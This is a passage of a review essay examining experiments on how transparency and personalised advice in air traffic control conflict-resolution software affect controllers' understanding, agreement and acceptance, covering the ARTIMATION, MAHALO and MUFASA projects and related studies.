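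In March 2025, Airbus and ENAC, the French civil aviation school that employs several of the ARTIMATION researchers, tested a digital assistant for resolving conflicts (ENAC, 2025). All eight participants held valid licences, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. The session was meant to assess the assistant and how it fitted into controllers' working methods, so it did not repeat the three-display experiment. Hamm did report better understanding in a 2026 test, but that test used different techniques, so it doesn't overturn the ARTIMATION result.

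### Does it matter which information is added?

Two earlier experiments also varied how much a conflict-resolution display revealed, but they focused on whether people accepted the advice. In *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*, Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) tested twelve aerospace students and found no overall effect of transparency on acceptance, although the effect varied with the geometry of the conflict. They treated the experiment as exploratory and proposed a larger one with professional controllers.

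*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) compared a group that saw the variables behind a system's advice on the screen with a group that had to infer them from the display. Both groups could preview the advice beside their own solution, but neither made full use of this. The experiment had 16 participants and found no significant difference between the groups in acceptance, workload or frustration. The group that saw the variables received more short-term collision alerts, so extra information may not be harmless.

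Neither result rules out an effect on understanding, which can improve while acceptance stays the same. The experiments also had only 12 or 16 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, measured understanding more directly, with ten students and staff at Delft University of Technology. In each scenario, software sent an aircraft through one extra turning point to avoid a conflict. The software divided the airspace into a grid, discarded the cells the aircraft couldn't safely use, and chose either the shortest path or the one with the most separation.

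Participants first saw the solution and a map of the safe turning points. They answered multiple-choice questions about the strategy behind the software's choice, why the software had not considered a particular point, and which settings would have to change to make another point possible. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw three more layers of information, added one at a time, and answered the same questions again after each one.

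Accuracy and confidence both rose as the layers appeared, but only on questions about reasons and settings. Everyone could already answer the simpler questions about what the software proposed or where it was sending the aircraft.

Part of the improvement may have come from the study design. Each layer of information was added to the previous ones, so whenever participants saw more information, they also had more time and another attempt at the same questions. The traffic was also static. The scoring partly explains the close match between confidence and accuracy. Participants could choose "Cannot answer", which Berning counted as not correct, and if they were very confident in that choice, Berning recorded their confidence as very low.

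A second comparison within the experiment avoids much of this problem. Participants saw the layers in two different orders, in separate sets of scenarios. In one order, the first layer coloured the usable cells by how good they were and gave the extra distance and the separation for any cell the participant pointed to. In the other, the first layer showed the grid and the limits on the software's search. With only the first layer added, participants gave more correct answers about strategy in the first order (p = .016) and more correct answers about settings in the second (p = .020). They had the same amount of time and had seen the same number of layers in both orders, so the content of the layer probably made the difference.

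In the right-angle conflict, the first kind of layer would explain why the software chose left over right, and the second would explain why it didn't propose a 10-degree turn. A controller given the wrong layer could study it carefully and still not be able to answer their question.

This may also explain why Berning's results look so different from ARTIMATION's. Berning's colours ranked the safe options by the software's own criterion, whereas ARTIMATION's heat map only separated safe paths from unsafe ones. But the studies also used different software and people, and Berning's participants had taken courses on air traffic control and human-machine systems. Nobody has yet tested working controllers on both kinds of display with the same questions.

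### Pilots choosing where to land

A NASA experiment from around 2016 is often cited in favour of explanations because they increased pilots' trust. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground-based dispatchers. When aircraft couldn't reach their planned airports, a program recommended where each should land instead. Each pilot worked under time pressure through six scenarios, each with six aircraft.

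The simplest display gave the recommended airport and runway and some basic facts. The second added the program's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%. The third also gave reasons for the recommendation, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. Pilots could look up the underlying weather reports and airport charts with all three displays.

Trust was lowest with the simplest display and highest with the one that gave reasons, and the effect was statistically significant. According to the abstract, pilots also agreed with the recommendations more often as transparency increased, but this effect was not significant (p > .10). Pilots followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations on average, depending on the display and the level of risk, which left little room for agreement to increase.

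The extra information did change how much the pilots checked. They looked at the weather reports or charts for 62% to 65% of recommendations with the simplest display, and for 28% to 44% with the other two. When the risk was low, they also explored other airports about half as often with the extra information. When the risk was high, they kept looking for alternatives whichever display they had.

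The reasons seem to have contributed little to this change, because pilots checked about as often when they saw only the probability as when they also saw the reasons. A pilot can judge how risky a landing is from a figure such as 55%, but can't see how the program arrived at that figure.

Sadler and colleagues did not test whether the pilots understood the program, but one interview suggests that at least one pilot did not. When asked how to improve the program, this pilot described what was effectively the decision method it already used. The experiment provides good evidence that information about risk can raise trust and reduce checking, but little evidence about whether giving reasons improves understanding.

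### When the rules are complicated

Explanations may be more useful when people have trouble applying the rules themselves. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) tested this with a computer game. Thirty-five students and staff at Cambridge each guided a character across a grid while eight computer-controlled characters crossed their path. Whenever two paths conflicted, a set of rules determined who had to give way.

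Players had the rules on paper and could see every fact they needed to apply them. One group had two rules, another had four and the third had nine. In the simplest version, the character with the higher rank had priority, unless only the other one had been assigned a task. Each player completed one round with hints and one without. A hint gave the argument that settled the conflict and one that had lost, for example that being on a task outweighed a higher rank. Collisions and slow decisions reduced the player's fuel, and the score was the fuel left at the end.

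Hints improved scores much more with nine rules than with two (p = .0004) or four (p = .015). With only two rules, players scored better without hints (p = .03), probably because they could work out the answer quickly and reading the hints used up limited time. Players reported a similar pattern. Six of the 11 people with two rules didn't find the hints useful, while nine of the 12 with nine rules found them very useful and mainly relied on them to decide what to do.

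That reliance makes it hard to interpret the higher scores as better understanding. A hint identified the relevant rule, so a player could follow it without having learned the rules or knowing which one would apply next time. People with nine rules also found the game less challenging with hints, as one would expect if they had less to work out. The researchers could have tested whether the players had learned anything by giving them new conflicts without hints and asking who should give way and why.

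The result also seems to conflict with the ARTIMATION interviews, in which participants considered the heat map and storyboard less useful in complex situations. However, the two studies made the task harder in different ways. In the game, the number of rules grew while each hint stayed short. In ARTIMATION, the traffic became more complicated, so the displays had to show more, but the algorithm's criteria stayed the same. A controller facing five aircraft might therefore benefit from one sentence stating the deciding criterion, even if a map of every path the software tried would be too much to read.

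## Does advice seem clearer when it matches what the operator would have done?

Advice probably does seem clearer when it matches what the operator would have done, though the evidence comes mainly from one experiment. In MAHALO, a European project that tested working controllers in 2021 and 2022, changing what the screen displayed made no clear difference to how well controllers said they understood the advice. At one of the two sites, changing the advice itself seems to have mattered more, and the advice that controllers there said they understood least was also the advice they agreed with least. It is hard to tell whether familiar advice is easier to understand or just easier to approve of.

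### Strange advice and familiar advice

Designers can explain advice better, or they can reduce the need for explanation by making the software solve conflicts the way the controller would. Researchers call this match between solutions conformance. MAHALO's *High-level questions*, a page on the project's website, defines it as an external similarity, which an observer can see by comparing the two solutions. The reasons behind them can differ. In the right-angle conflict, conformance is perfect even if the controller turns the northbound aircraft left out of habit and the software chooses the same turn to save distance.

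Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, cross conformance with transparency and describe how a controller might react in each case:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI": it does something strange, and I don't see why | "Peculiar AI": it does something strange, but I see why |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI": it does the right thing, but I don't see why | "Perfect AI": it does the right thing, and I see why |

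The grid is based on two assumptions. One is that a more informative display always produces understanding, which the ARTIMATION ratings give reason to doubt. The other is that the controller's usual solution is the right one, though habits can be inefficient.

Nunes and colleagues predicted that controllers would accept more advice when it matched their own solutions and when the display revealed more. The researchers expected transparency to help most when the advice differed from what the controller would have done, because that is when the advice could be puzzling.

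### How the experiment worked

Westin and colleagues tested 34 controllers, excluded two because their data were faulty, and analysed data from the other 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). Other project documents count 35 or 36 controllers. Most were veterans, and their average experience was 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. These were six traffic situations, each repeated six times. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude that would have collided if nobody acted. The researchers set the predicted miss distance to zero so that the geometry would not bias controllers towards one solution.

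Four to six weeks later, the same controllers came back for the runs with the automated agent and its advice. The researchers used two of the six situations, one with flight paths at an angle of 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. The advice came from three sources:

| Advice | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Personal | Patterns in that controller's own solutions |
| Group | A neural network trained on many controllers' solutions |
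| Optimised | A program that ignored controllers' preferences, and tried to keep the aircraft separated with the least deviation from their routes |

The optimised advice came from a conventional algorithm combined with a learning one. The conventional algorithm treats the flight as if other aircraft repelled it and its destination attracted it. The learning algorithm tuned how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act.

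The display had three levels of detail. The simplest showed only a line for the advised heading. The next added the solution space diagram, and the most detailed added text that included the target miss distance. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering every combination of advice and display in both conflicts.

The researchers recorded acceptance, workload, response time and how much controllers changed the advised miss distance, along with the ratings of agreement, similarity and understanding described earlier.

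Nunes and colleagues had planned for the text to explain why the software preferred one solution to another, for example because it caused less deviation from the route. Westin and colleagues describe a text that explained the chosen solution and gave its target distance, but they mention no comparison with an alternative. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about explanations that compare solutions.

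### What controllers said they understood

The display's level of detail had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures. Westin and colleagues had expected more positive responses to the detailed displays, but responses to them tended to be slightly less positive.

The researchers compared understanding across all nine combinations of advice and display in a single test, which can show that some combinations differ but can't separate the effect of the display from that of the advice. The differences were significant in Sweden for both the 68-degree conflict (p < .001) and the 134-degree conflict (p = .002), but for neither conflict in Italy.

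The researchers then compared pairs of conditions, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons, and found no significant differences. Any claim about which advice was hard to understand therefore depends on the spread of the ratings. The table shows the range of the middle half of the Swedish ratings, where 6 is the highest score.

| Conflict and advice | Heading line | Diagram added | Text added |
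|---|---|---|---|
| 68 degrees, personal | 5–6 | 6–6 | 4.8–6 |
| 68 degrees, group | 3–6 | 3–5.3 | 3–5.3 |
| 68 degrees, optimised | 5–6 | 3.8–6 | 5–6 |
| 134 degrees, personal | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| 134 degrees, group | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| 134 degrees, optimised | 3.8–6 | 4–6 | 3–5.3 |

The group advice received the lowest ratings in the 68-degree conflict, and the optimised advice received the lowest in the 134-degree conflict. Agreement followed the same pattern, this time with significant pairwise differences. In the 68-degree conflict, controllers agreed less with the group advice than with the personal (p = .003) or optimised advice (p = .002). In the 134-degree conflict, they agreed less with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice (p < .001 for both).

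Personal advice scored high in both conflicts, even when the screen showed only a line. The middle half of the ratings for that combination lay between 5 and 6, so most of these controllers thought they understood the advice, although the grid classes it as "confusing" AI, with the controller saying "I don't understand why". The "perfect" combination of personal advice and full text scored no higher, but it had hardly any room to, since at least half of the controllers already gave the top score to personal advice with the diagram.

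Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from the project that personalised advice with low transparency brought the greatest benefits, and that transparency isn't required as long as the system does the right thing. The ratings support a narrower claim, that controllers who receive advice close to what they would have done mostly don't feel that an explanation is missing. Those controllers could still be wrong about why the software gave the advice.

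The Italian results also contradict the idea that controllers generally prefer personal advice. In the 68-degree conflict, the Italian controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with their own personal advice (p = .028). With the simplest display, they also rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice was (p = .005). The advice was called "personal" because of how the researchers made it, so controllers didn't necessarily recognise it as their own.

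### The distance each controller prefers

Part of the difference between the sites probably comes from the optimised advice. The program had different options to choose from at each site, and it tended to choose different kinds of solution.

| | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Target miss distance, 68-degree conflict | 6.6 nm | 10.7 nm |
| Target miss distance, 134-degree conflict | 7.7 nm | 10.5 nm |
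| When the advice appeared | 20 seconds into the run | 96 to 114 seconds into the run |

In the right-angle conflict, advice that aimed for 6.6 nm and appeared after 20 seconds would call for a turn of about 14 degrees. Advice that aimed for 10.5 nm and appeared after 96 seconds would call for about 32 degrees, because the aircraft would be much closer together by then. A controller could easily find the first turn sensible and the second excessive, although both come from an "optimised" system.

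But a wide margin can't be the whole explanation. The Swedish controllers agreed fairly well with the optimised advice in the 68-degree conflict, where its target miss distance was 10.7 nm. They changed that distance by 2.0 nm on average, compared with 0.7 nm for personal advice, yet gave the optimised advice higher agreement ratings than the group advice. They may have liked the choice of aircraft and direction but thought the turn was too large.

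To examine preferred distance directly, Westin and colleagues calculated the average distance each controller had left in the 36 conflicts they had solved alone, and compared it with the target distance in the optimised advice. At each site, they split the controllers into the half whose averages were closer to the target and the half whose averages were further from it. Both halves received identical advice, so any difference between them must come from the controllers themselves.

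The controllers with closer preferences gave significantly higher ratings for understanding in two of 12 comparisons (two sites, two conflicts and three displays): the Italian 68-degree conflict with the text (p = .031) and the Swedish 134-degree conflict with only the heading line (p = .038). If preference made no difference and the comparisons were independent, two or more would still reach p < .05 about 12% of the time.

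The other measures make a chance result less likely. Applying the same split to all seven measures gives 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach the .05 level by chance. Eleven reached it, and in ten of those the controllers with closer preferences responded more favourably. For instance, they changed the advice less or rated it as more like their own solution. Preferred distance probably affected the response to advice in general, but its effect on reported understanding is less certain.

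### Why more detail could lower acceptance

Suppose the software in the right-angle conflict aims for 10.5 nm of separation, which takes an immediate turn of about 21 degrees. A controller who is content with 7 nm and sees only the heading line has to estimate what the turn would achieve. With the diagram, the controller can also see that the heading lies about 11 degrees outside the conflict triangle. With the text, the controller knows that the target is 3.5 nm more than they want. A 15-degree turn would leave 7.4 nm, so the controller issues that instead.

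On MAHALO's scale, this counts as a lower level of acceptance than carrying out the advice as given. Yet the controller has learned what the software's solution was meant to achieve and used the information sensibly. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should help operators decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding needn't increase acceptance. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, CORDIS's official summary of the project, likewise says that if software gives poor advice, a display that shows how it works ought to make controllers agree with it less.

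In the Swedish 134-degree conflict with the text, the half of the controllers whose preferences were further from the 10.5 nm target reduced the advised distance by a median of 3.24 nm, and the other half by 1.05 nm. This shows that preferences mattered, but not that the text caused the reductions, because the two halves differed in the same direction with the simpler displays.

The Italian 68-degree conflict provides better evidence about the text. With only the heading line, the controllers whose preferences were further from the target agreed with the advice more than the others (p = .031). With the text, the order reversed, although this difference wasn't significant (p = .094). Most of the Italian controllers left a wider margin than the software's 6.6 nm when they worked alone. Some may have looked at the line, assumed that the turn left their usual margin, and changed their minds when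 they read the figure. If so, the text lowered their agreement by correcting a mistake.

More detail didn't always have this effect. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with personal and optimised advice fell as the display became more detailed, while agreement with group advice rose. *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* (Westin, Hilburn and colleagues, 2020) can only have predicted that a display could expose familiar advice as inefficient and lead controllers to reject it, because the paper appeared before MAHALO ran its experiments. It is sometimes credited with finding this. The fall in agreement with personal advice fits the prediction, but controllers may also have rejected that advice because it was a poor copy of what they do.

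### Does "I understand" mean "I would have done this"?

If ratings of understanding partly reflect approval, they should drop when advice departs from a controller's own habits, even if everyone has the same information. The Italian 68-degree conflict with the text comes close to testing this. All 18 controllers saw the same turn, the same diagram and the same target of 6.6 nm, but the half who would have left a similar distance themselves reported understanding the advice better than the other half did.

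Another possible explanation is that the lower ratings were accurate. The text gave the target but apparently not the reason for it, which has to do with how a learning algorithm tuned a setting. A controller who normally leaves 9 nm is more likely to wonder why anyone would choose 6.6, and so to notice that the reason is missing. A controller who normally leaves 7 nm has a reason for doing so, perhaps to allow for a pilot who turns late, and may assume that it also explains the software's choice. That controller would then report more understanding, although neither of them knows how the setting was tuned.

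Adding a sentence about why the system chose that distance might raise the lower rating if operators didn't know the reason, but a better explanation won't raise it much if they only meant that they would have done something else.

Some of the results suggest that understanding a solution is different from approving of it. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, acceptance, agreement and similarity all varied significantly between conditions, but understanding did not. At least some controllers must have understood why the system chose its solution even though they would have chosen a different one. But the understanding ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference.

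The Swedish results may also have arisen because some of the advice was odd by anyone's standards. The group network learned from controllers who often chose different aircraft and turned them in different directions. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) warns that group models can absorb conflicting strategies in this way. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers often changed the size or direction of the turn the group network advised. If the advice itself was strange, the low ratings for understanding would be accurate but would not be evidence about personal habits.

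The procedure could also have made the ratings correlate, because controllers gave all three in the same pause. A controller who has just overruled the system has a motive to rate it lower on every item.

It would have helped to separate these possibilities if the researchers had asked controllers a question with a right answer, such as what miss distance the optimised system would aim for in a new conflict, after they had seen several runs. A Swedish controller who disliked the wide turns but understood the system would have answered "about 10.5 nm". One who approved of the advice because it looked familiar might have given their own preferred distance instead. Approval most likely contributes to the ratings, but without such a question nobody can tell how much.

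### How far two conflicts can take the argument

Every condition used the same two conflicts, which kept the comparisons fair, but the results may depend on those conflicts. Controllers saw each conflict nine times, so a controller who had read the target distance in one run could have remembered it in a later run that showed only the heading line. The researchers varied the order of the runs, which prevented one display from always coming last, but such memories would still make the displays seem more alike than they are.

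The advice also always solved the conflict by turning only one aircraft. According to CORDIS, some controllers preferred to turn both slightly, so no advisory in the experiment could have fully matched their solution. In the right-angle conflict, for example, such a controller might turn both aircraft 6 degrees left. Advice to turn just one of them by 15 degrees would be unfamiliar to that controller, even if it matched their usual distance.

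The Swedish optimised advice also appeared later than most of the personal advice, so many controllers had probably settled on a plan before they saw it. Cocchioni and colleagues now recommend giving advice before the operator has decided what to do. A controller who already has a plan must compare it with the advice, and may report that effort as a lack of understanding.

### Can software learn what a controller would do?

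The personal advice was the weakest part of the experiment, mainly because there was too little data. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few for it to learn reliably. Instead, they based the advice on consistent patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. Linköping University's *MAHALO* page calls this conventional data analysis.

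Six solutions are enough for the software to copy a controller who does the same thing every time. A few controllers did, always turning the same aircraft right to pass behind the other and leaving a similar distance between them. Most varied which aircraft they turned, the direction and the distance. If a controller turns the northbound aircraft left three times and the eastbound aircraft right three times, the software has no single solution to copy.

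In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2019), van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 12 novices. These networks predicted their own user's solutions better than networks trained on everyone's data, and were most accurate for the most consistent novices. The 2025 survey reports that Guleria's team needed more than 570 recorded conflicts to model two controllers, and that those models could predict only heading changes. It also found signs that experienced controllers are more consistent, which would make them easier to imitate and perhaps less willing to accept solutions unlike their own. The later studies it describes measured how well models predicted controllers' solutions or whether controllers accepted the advice, but not whether they understood it.

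Even an exact copy of a controller's solution might not satisfy everyone. Westin, Borst and Hilburn note in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* that controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they thought these came from automation. A copy also repeats the controller's inefficiencies. Guleria's team therefore tried software that generates several compromises between the controller's usual solution and the most efficient one, scores each for similarity and efficiency, and picks the one with the highest weighted total. Controllers liked these compromises almost as much as the copies.

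A compromise is harder to explain than either of the solutions it falls between. Suppose a controller normally turns the northbound aircraft 20 degrees, the most efficient safe turn is 11 degrees, and the software advises 15. A truthful explanation of the 15 degrees would include how much weight the designers gave the controller's habits. A controller who knew about separation and distance but not about that weight could not work out from the traffic why the software chose 15.

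Westin and colleagues suggest a simpler approach: optimise the solution, but let controllers adjust certain settings, starting with the separation margin. Preferred margins do seem to vary between controllers. In *Individual Differences in the Effect of Vertical Separation on Conflict Detection*, 14 controllers judged the risk similarly when two aircraft were at the same altitude, but as the vertical gap grew to 2,000 and 4,000 feet, some lowered their estimates much more than others. Kent and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Agent Mallard. Controllers would comment on its choice of strategy rather than on low-level numbers, and the designers would record where and why the controllers' preferences differ from its library.

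An adjustable margin would make part of the advice easier to understand, not just make it seem clearer. If a controller sets the margin to 7 nm and the software then advises a 14-degree turn, the controller knows why the turn isn't 21 degrees, because they chose the margin that determined its size. The direction of the turn would still need to be explained.

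## When do understanding and acceptance come apart?

Operators sometimes reject a solution they understand and sometimes carry out one they can't explain or don't like. The best-known experiment on this comes from MUFASA, a European project that preceded MAHALO. Controllers in the experiment rejected a quarter of the solutions they had used themselves about three weeks earlier.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

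The MUFASA researchers wanted to know whether controllers would accept software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. The researchers had no such software, so they faked it. Hilburn, Westin and Borst published the experiment in 2014, and Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), gives a fuller account.

Sixteen controllers at the Shannon centre in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first solved conflicts without advice. The researchers had designed four traffic situations to contain one conflict each, then made four versions of each situation by rotating and relabelling it. The simulator ran at four times normal speed. Controllers could change headings and speeds but not altitudes, and they used a simplified solution space diagram.

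When the controllers returned, a supposed automated aid proposed a solution to each planted conflict. Half of the proposals replayed what that controller had done, and half replayed a colleague's different solution, which also worked. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. The researchers told them that every proposal would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

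| Source of the proposal | Accepted | Rejected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | 192 (75.0%) | 64 (25.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 145 (56.6%) | 111 (43.4%) | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often (p = .005) and gave them higher agreement ratings. The totals work out to 32 proposals per controller, but the thesis describes only 16, so the percentages are safer to use than the counts.

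Controllers seem to have thought before rejecting their own solutions, since they took 6.0 seconds on average to reject one and 4.4 seconds to accept one. The simulator ran faster than real time, so the aircraft covered 24 seconds' worth of flight in those 6 seconds.

Some of the rejections may have reflected only small disagreements, because the screen had just an accept button and a reject button. In the right-angle conflict, a controller who liked the left turn but wanted 20 degrees instead of 15 would have had to reject the proposal, whereas MAHALO would have recorded an acceptance with a small change.

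### Does a controller understand their own solution?

Those 64 rejections don't show that controllers understood the advice they refused, because MUFASA never asked whether they understood it. Each controller had once chosen the same solution and presumably knew why, but none of them knew that this was the reason the system proposed it. No software had ranked any solutions; the system was replaying the controller's own choice from a few weeks earlier. At most, a controller could see a reason that a person might have for choosing the solution.

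A 2015 follow-up by Westin and colleagues suggests that people can lose track of even their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solved the same conflict four times without noticing the repetition. The conflict had the same geometry as the running example. The researchers later showed the controllers a still picture of it and asked how they would solve it. Four said they would turn aircraft A behind aircraft B, and nobody suggested the reverse. Yet in the simulator, when controllers had turned only one aircraft, they had most often turned B behind A.

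The controllers had more time to think about a still picture than they would have with live traffic, so they may have been describing what they considered good practice. Even so, their accounts did not match their behaviour. Westin and colleagues add that controllers find it hard to say why they chose a solution, and often call it "obvious". A controller who acted out of habit may be unable to recall a reason for the solution when it is later presented as advice.

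The follow-up also tested how consistent controllers are, because a controller who solves the same conflict differently each week will reject some of their old solutions. The number of consistent controllers depends on what counts as the same solution. Eleven of the 14 made the same broad choice at least three times out of four. Seven of them usually made the first aircraft they turned pass behind the other, and four made it pass in front. Only eight of the 14 regularly let the same aircraft pass first. When the aircraft, the type of manoeuvre and its direction all had to match, three controllers were consistent according to the 2015 paper, but only one according to the thesis.

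Controllers' changeable habits could therefore explain many of MUFASA's rejections, and so could flaws in the copies of their solutions. The thesis describes the copies as exact replays, but the 2015 paper describes a mix of exact copies and averages of several solutions. Controllers could also move the other aircraft as they liked, so a solution that had worked well in one run might have suited the traffic less well in the next. Some controllers may also have watched their original solution play out and decided it was poor.

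MUFASA is therefore good evidence that controllers sometimes reject familiar advice, but weak evidence that they understood the advice they rejected. Westin also mentions clearer mismatches, in which a controller rejected a proposal they agreed with or accepted one they disagreed with, but describes these as occasional and gives no count.

### A clearer display, but no more acceptance

The nine Swedish trainees also tested two displays. One was the simplified diagram from MUFASA, a ring that marked the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed the diagram's full triangles, which also cover other speeds and make it easier to see which aircraft causes each restriction. Each trainee received two proposals with each display, one based on their own usual solution and one on a colleague's.

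The trainees accepted 13 of 18 proposals (72.2%) with each display. But when asked to compare the displays directly, they strongly favoured the triangles for understanding why the system had suggested a solution. They also found the triangles more cluttered.

The evidence that understanding improved while acceptance did not is weaker than it first appears. When the trainees rated each display separately, they generally said they understood the suggestions with both. Westin and colleagues also acknowledge that the triangles did not necessarily explain why the system had suggested one solution instead of another. By better understanding, the trainees probably meant that they could see more clearly why a proposal would work.

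The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 proposals in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports that this difference was not significant. However, the test could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance, because with 18 proposals per display, a single different answer changes the rate by 5.6 percentage points.

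The triangles may still have changed what people thought. Trainees' agreement ratings for their colleagues' solutions were highest when they saw the triangles, perhaps because the triangles revealed options they had not considered. This difference wasn't significant either, but it illustrates how a display could change a controller's opinion of a solution without changing which button they press.

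### Why operators reject advice they understand

**Different safety margins** can lead a controller to reject advice they fully understand. In the right-angle conflict, for example, a 15-degree turn leaves 7.4 nm, which is too little for a controller who wants 9 nm. MAHALO's results suggest that preferred margins do affect how controllers respond to advice. The Swedish follow-up may have had the same problem, because its copies reproduced each controller's usual pattern, but controllers varied a great deal in the exact size of their turns.

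Procter and colleagues found that controllers may distrust software that is transparent and safe if it does not control traffic the way a competent colleague would. One participant described becoming steadily more negative each time the software failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Seeing what the software did gave this controller more reason to dislike it. Kent and colleagues note that optimised routes can look erratic to controllers and be hard to express in standard radio phrases. A controller might understand why a winding route saves fuel but reject it because explaining it to the pilot would take too many instructions.

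Controllers may also reject sound advice because they fear losing track of the traffic. They often prefer to turn one aircraft behind another because they can then stop watching the pair, whereas a turn in front usually needs more monitoring. Several of the Shannon controllers said that the display made them feel "driven" and reactive, and that they cut short their assessment of conflicts when they were busy. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that tools which restrict people to rare interventions erode the skills they need for unexpected events. These are good reasons for controllers to keep making their own plans, but none of this evidence records a controller rejecting a particular proposal for fear of losing track of the traffic, so this cause is plausible but not established.

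The follow-up directly tested whether controllers distrusted proposals because of their source. Five experienced controllers received proposals that the researchers attributed to another controller in one session and to automation in the other. They accepted 19 of the 20 proposals. The one they rejected was labelled as automation but was based on the controller's own usual solution, though a single rejection does not prove bias. In a final questionnaire, the group slightly favoured the human source, rating its solutions as safer and more like their own. Two of the five gave neutral answers throughout.

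Other studies offer more support for distrust as an explanation. Westin describes an experiment by Fuld and colleagues in which operators watched replays of their own work without recognising it. They were more likely to attribute the errors to automation than to themselves, who had made them. In small trials of CORA, EUROCONTROL's resolution assistant, controllers sometimes doubted that a suggested solution would work and spent a long time searching the list for one they preferred. Concern about blame may also matter. According to *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing how psychologists work with AI, professionals often resist technically correct recommendations because of uncertainty and the risk to their reputation.

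### Accepting advice without understanding or agreeing with it

The five experienced controllers who accepted almost everything also provide the most direct evidence of reluctant acceptance. In a questionnaire, two of them said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and the other three said they had not. (The 2015 paper reports two out of six, but only five people took part.) Westin also writes that "all participants did not inspect the conflict" before accepting, which probably means that nobody did but could mean that only some did. The agreement ratings were generally high, so the disagreements can't have been frequent or strong.

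One participant reported following every suggestion and having "no reason to distrust them". This was sensible, because the researchers had promised that every proposal would solve the conflict, so there was little point in checking. But the belief that the experimenter's system must be right can't be the whole explanation for acceptance. The controllers in Shannon rejected 34% of proposals and the Swedish trainees rejected 28%, although both groups had received the same assurance. Some people may also accept advice to find out how well a tool performs without their interference. Another researcher has suggested this explanation for students who followed a diagnostic aid even when it was wrong.

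Time pressure appears to have a large effect on acceptance in MUFASA. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic (p = .004), and they tended to answer a little faster when it was busy. The original paper suggested that busy controllers had not fully evaluated the advice. In the thesis's final discussion, Westin instead prefers the explanation that controllers evaluated proposals adequately in both conditions but had time to try alternatives when traffic was light.

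These explanations are hard to tell apart because the busy and light runs used different conflicts. The thesis later analysed how the same 16 controllers had solved each conflict without advice. The last column shows the largest group of controllers who let the same aircraft pass first at least three times out of four.

| Traffic | Conflict | Controllers who regularly let the same aircraft pass first |
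|---|---|---|
| Busy | 1 | 15 of 16 |
| Busy | 4 | 16 of 16 |
| Light | 2 | 6 of 16 |
| Light | 3 | 11 of 16 |

The busy runs happened to contain the two conflicts on which nearly everyone agreed. Controllers would probably accept advice on such conflicts more often even with plenty of time. Agreement ratings were also higher in busy traffic (p = .014), as one would expect if the advice was more obviously suitable, but not if controllers were giving in to it. An experiment would have to present the same conflict in light and heavy traffic to isolate the effect of time pressure.

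**Deference** means accepting advice because of who or what gives it. In experiments with members of the public, Zhang found that people relied too much on AI recommendations, particularly when decisions were hard and after repeated use. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier research in which decision support led to overreliance and poorer judgement even though a person kept formal authority.

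Operators can also defer as a deliberate policy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a philosophical case for accepting advice by default from systems that have proven reliable, with a human ready to override them. Operators who followed this policy would accept nearly all advice because of the system's record, so their acceptance rate would not show whether they knew the reason for any particular piece of advice.

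People can also agree with a recommendation while rejecting the reason for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied recommendations and reasons separately in a study of 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each participant read replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the decision that best fitted the participant's values, but gave reasons that didn't fit those values. Another gave reasons that fitted but recommended the opposite decision. The third gave both a recommendation and reasons that fitted.

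When participants chose an adviser to consult, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision (40% of choices). When they considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched them on both. They rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about consultation and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. Choosing an adviser is not the same as following its advice, and moral dilemmas, unlike traffic conflicts, have no minimum separation to check. But the study is good evidence that people respond separately to the reasons and the recommendation, and a single accept button can't record both responses.

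### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

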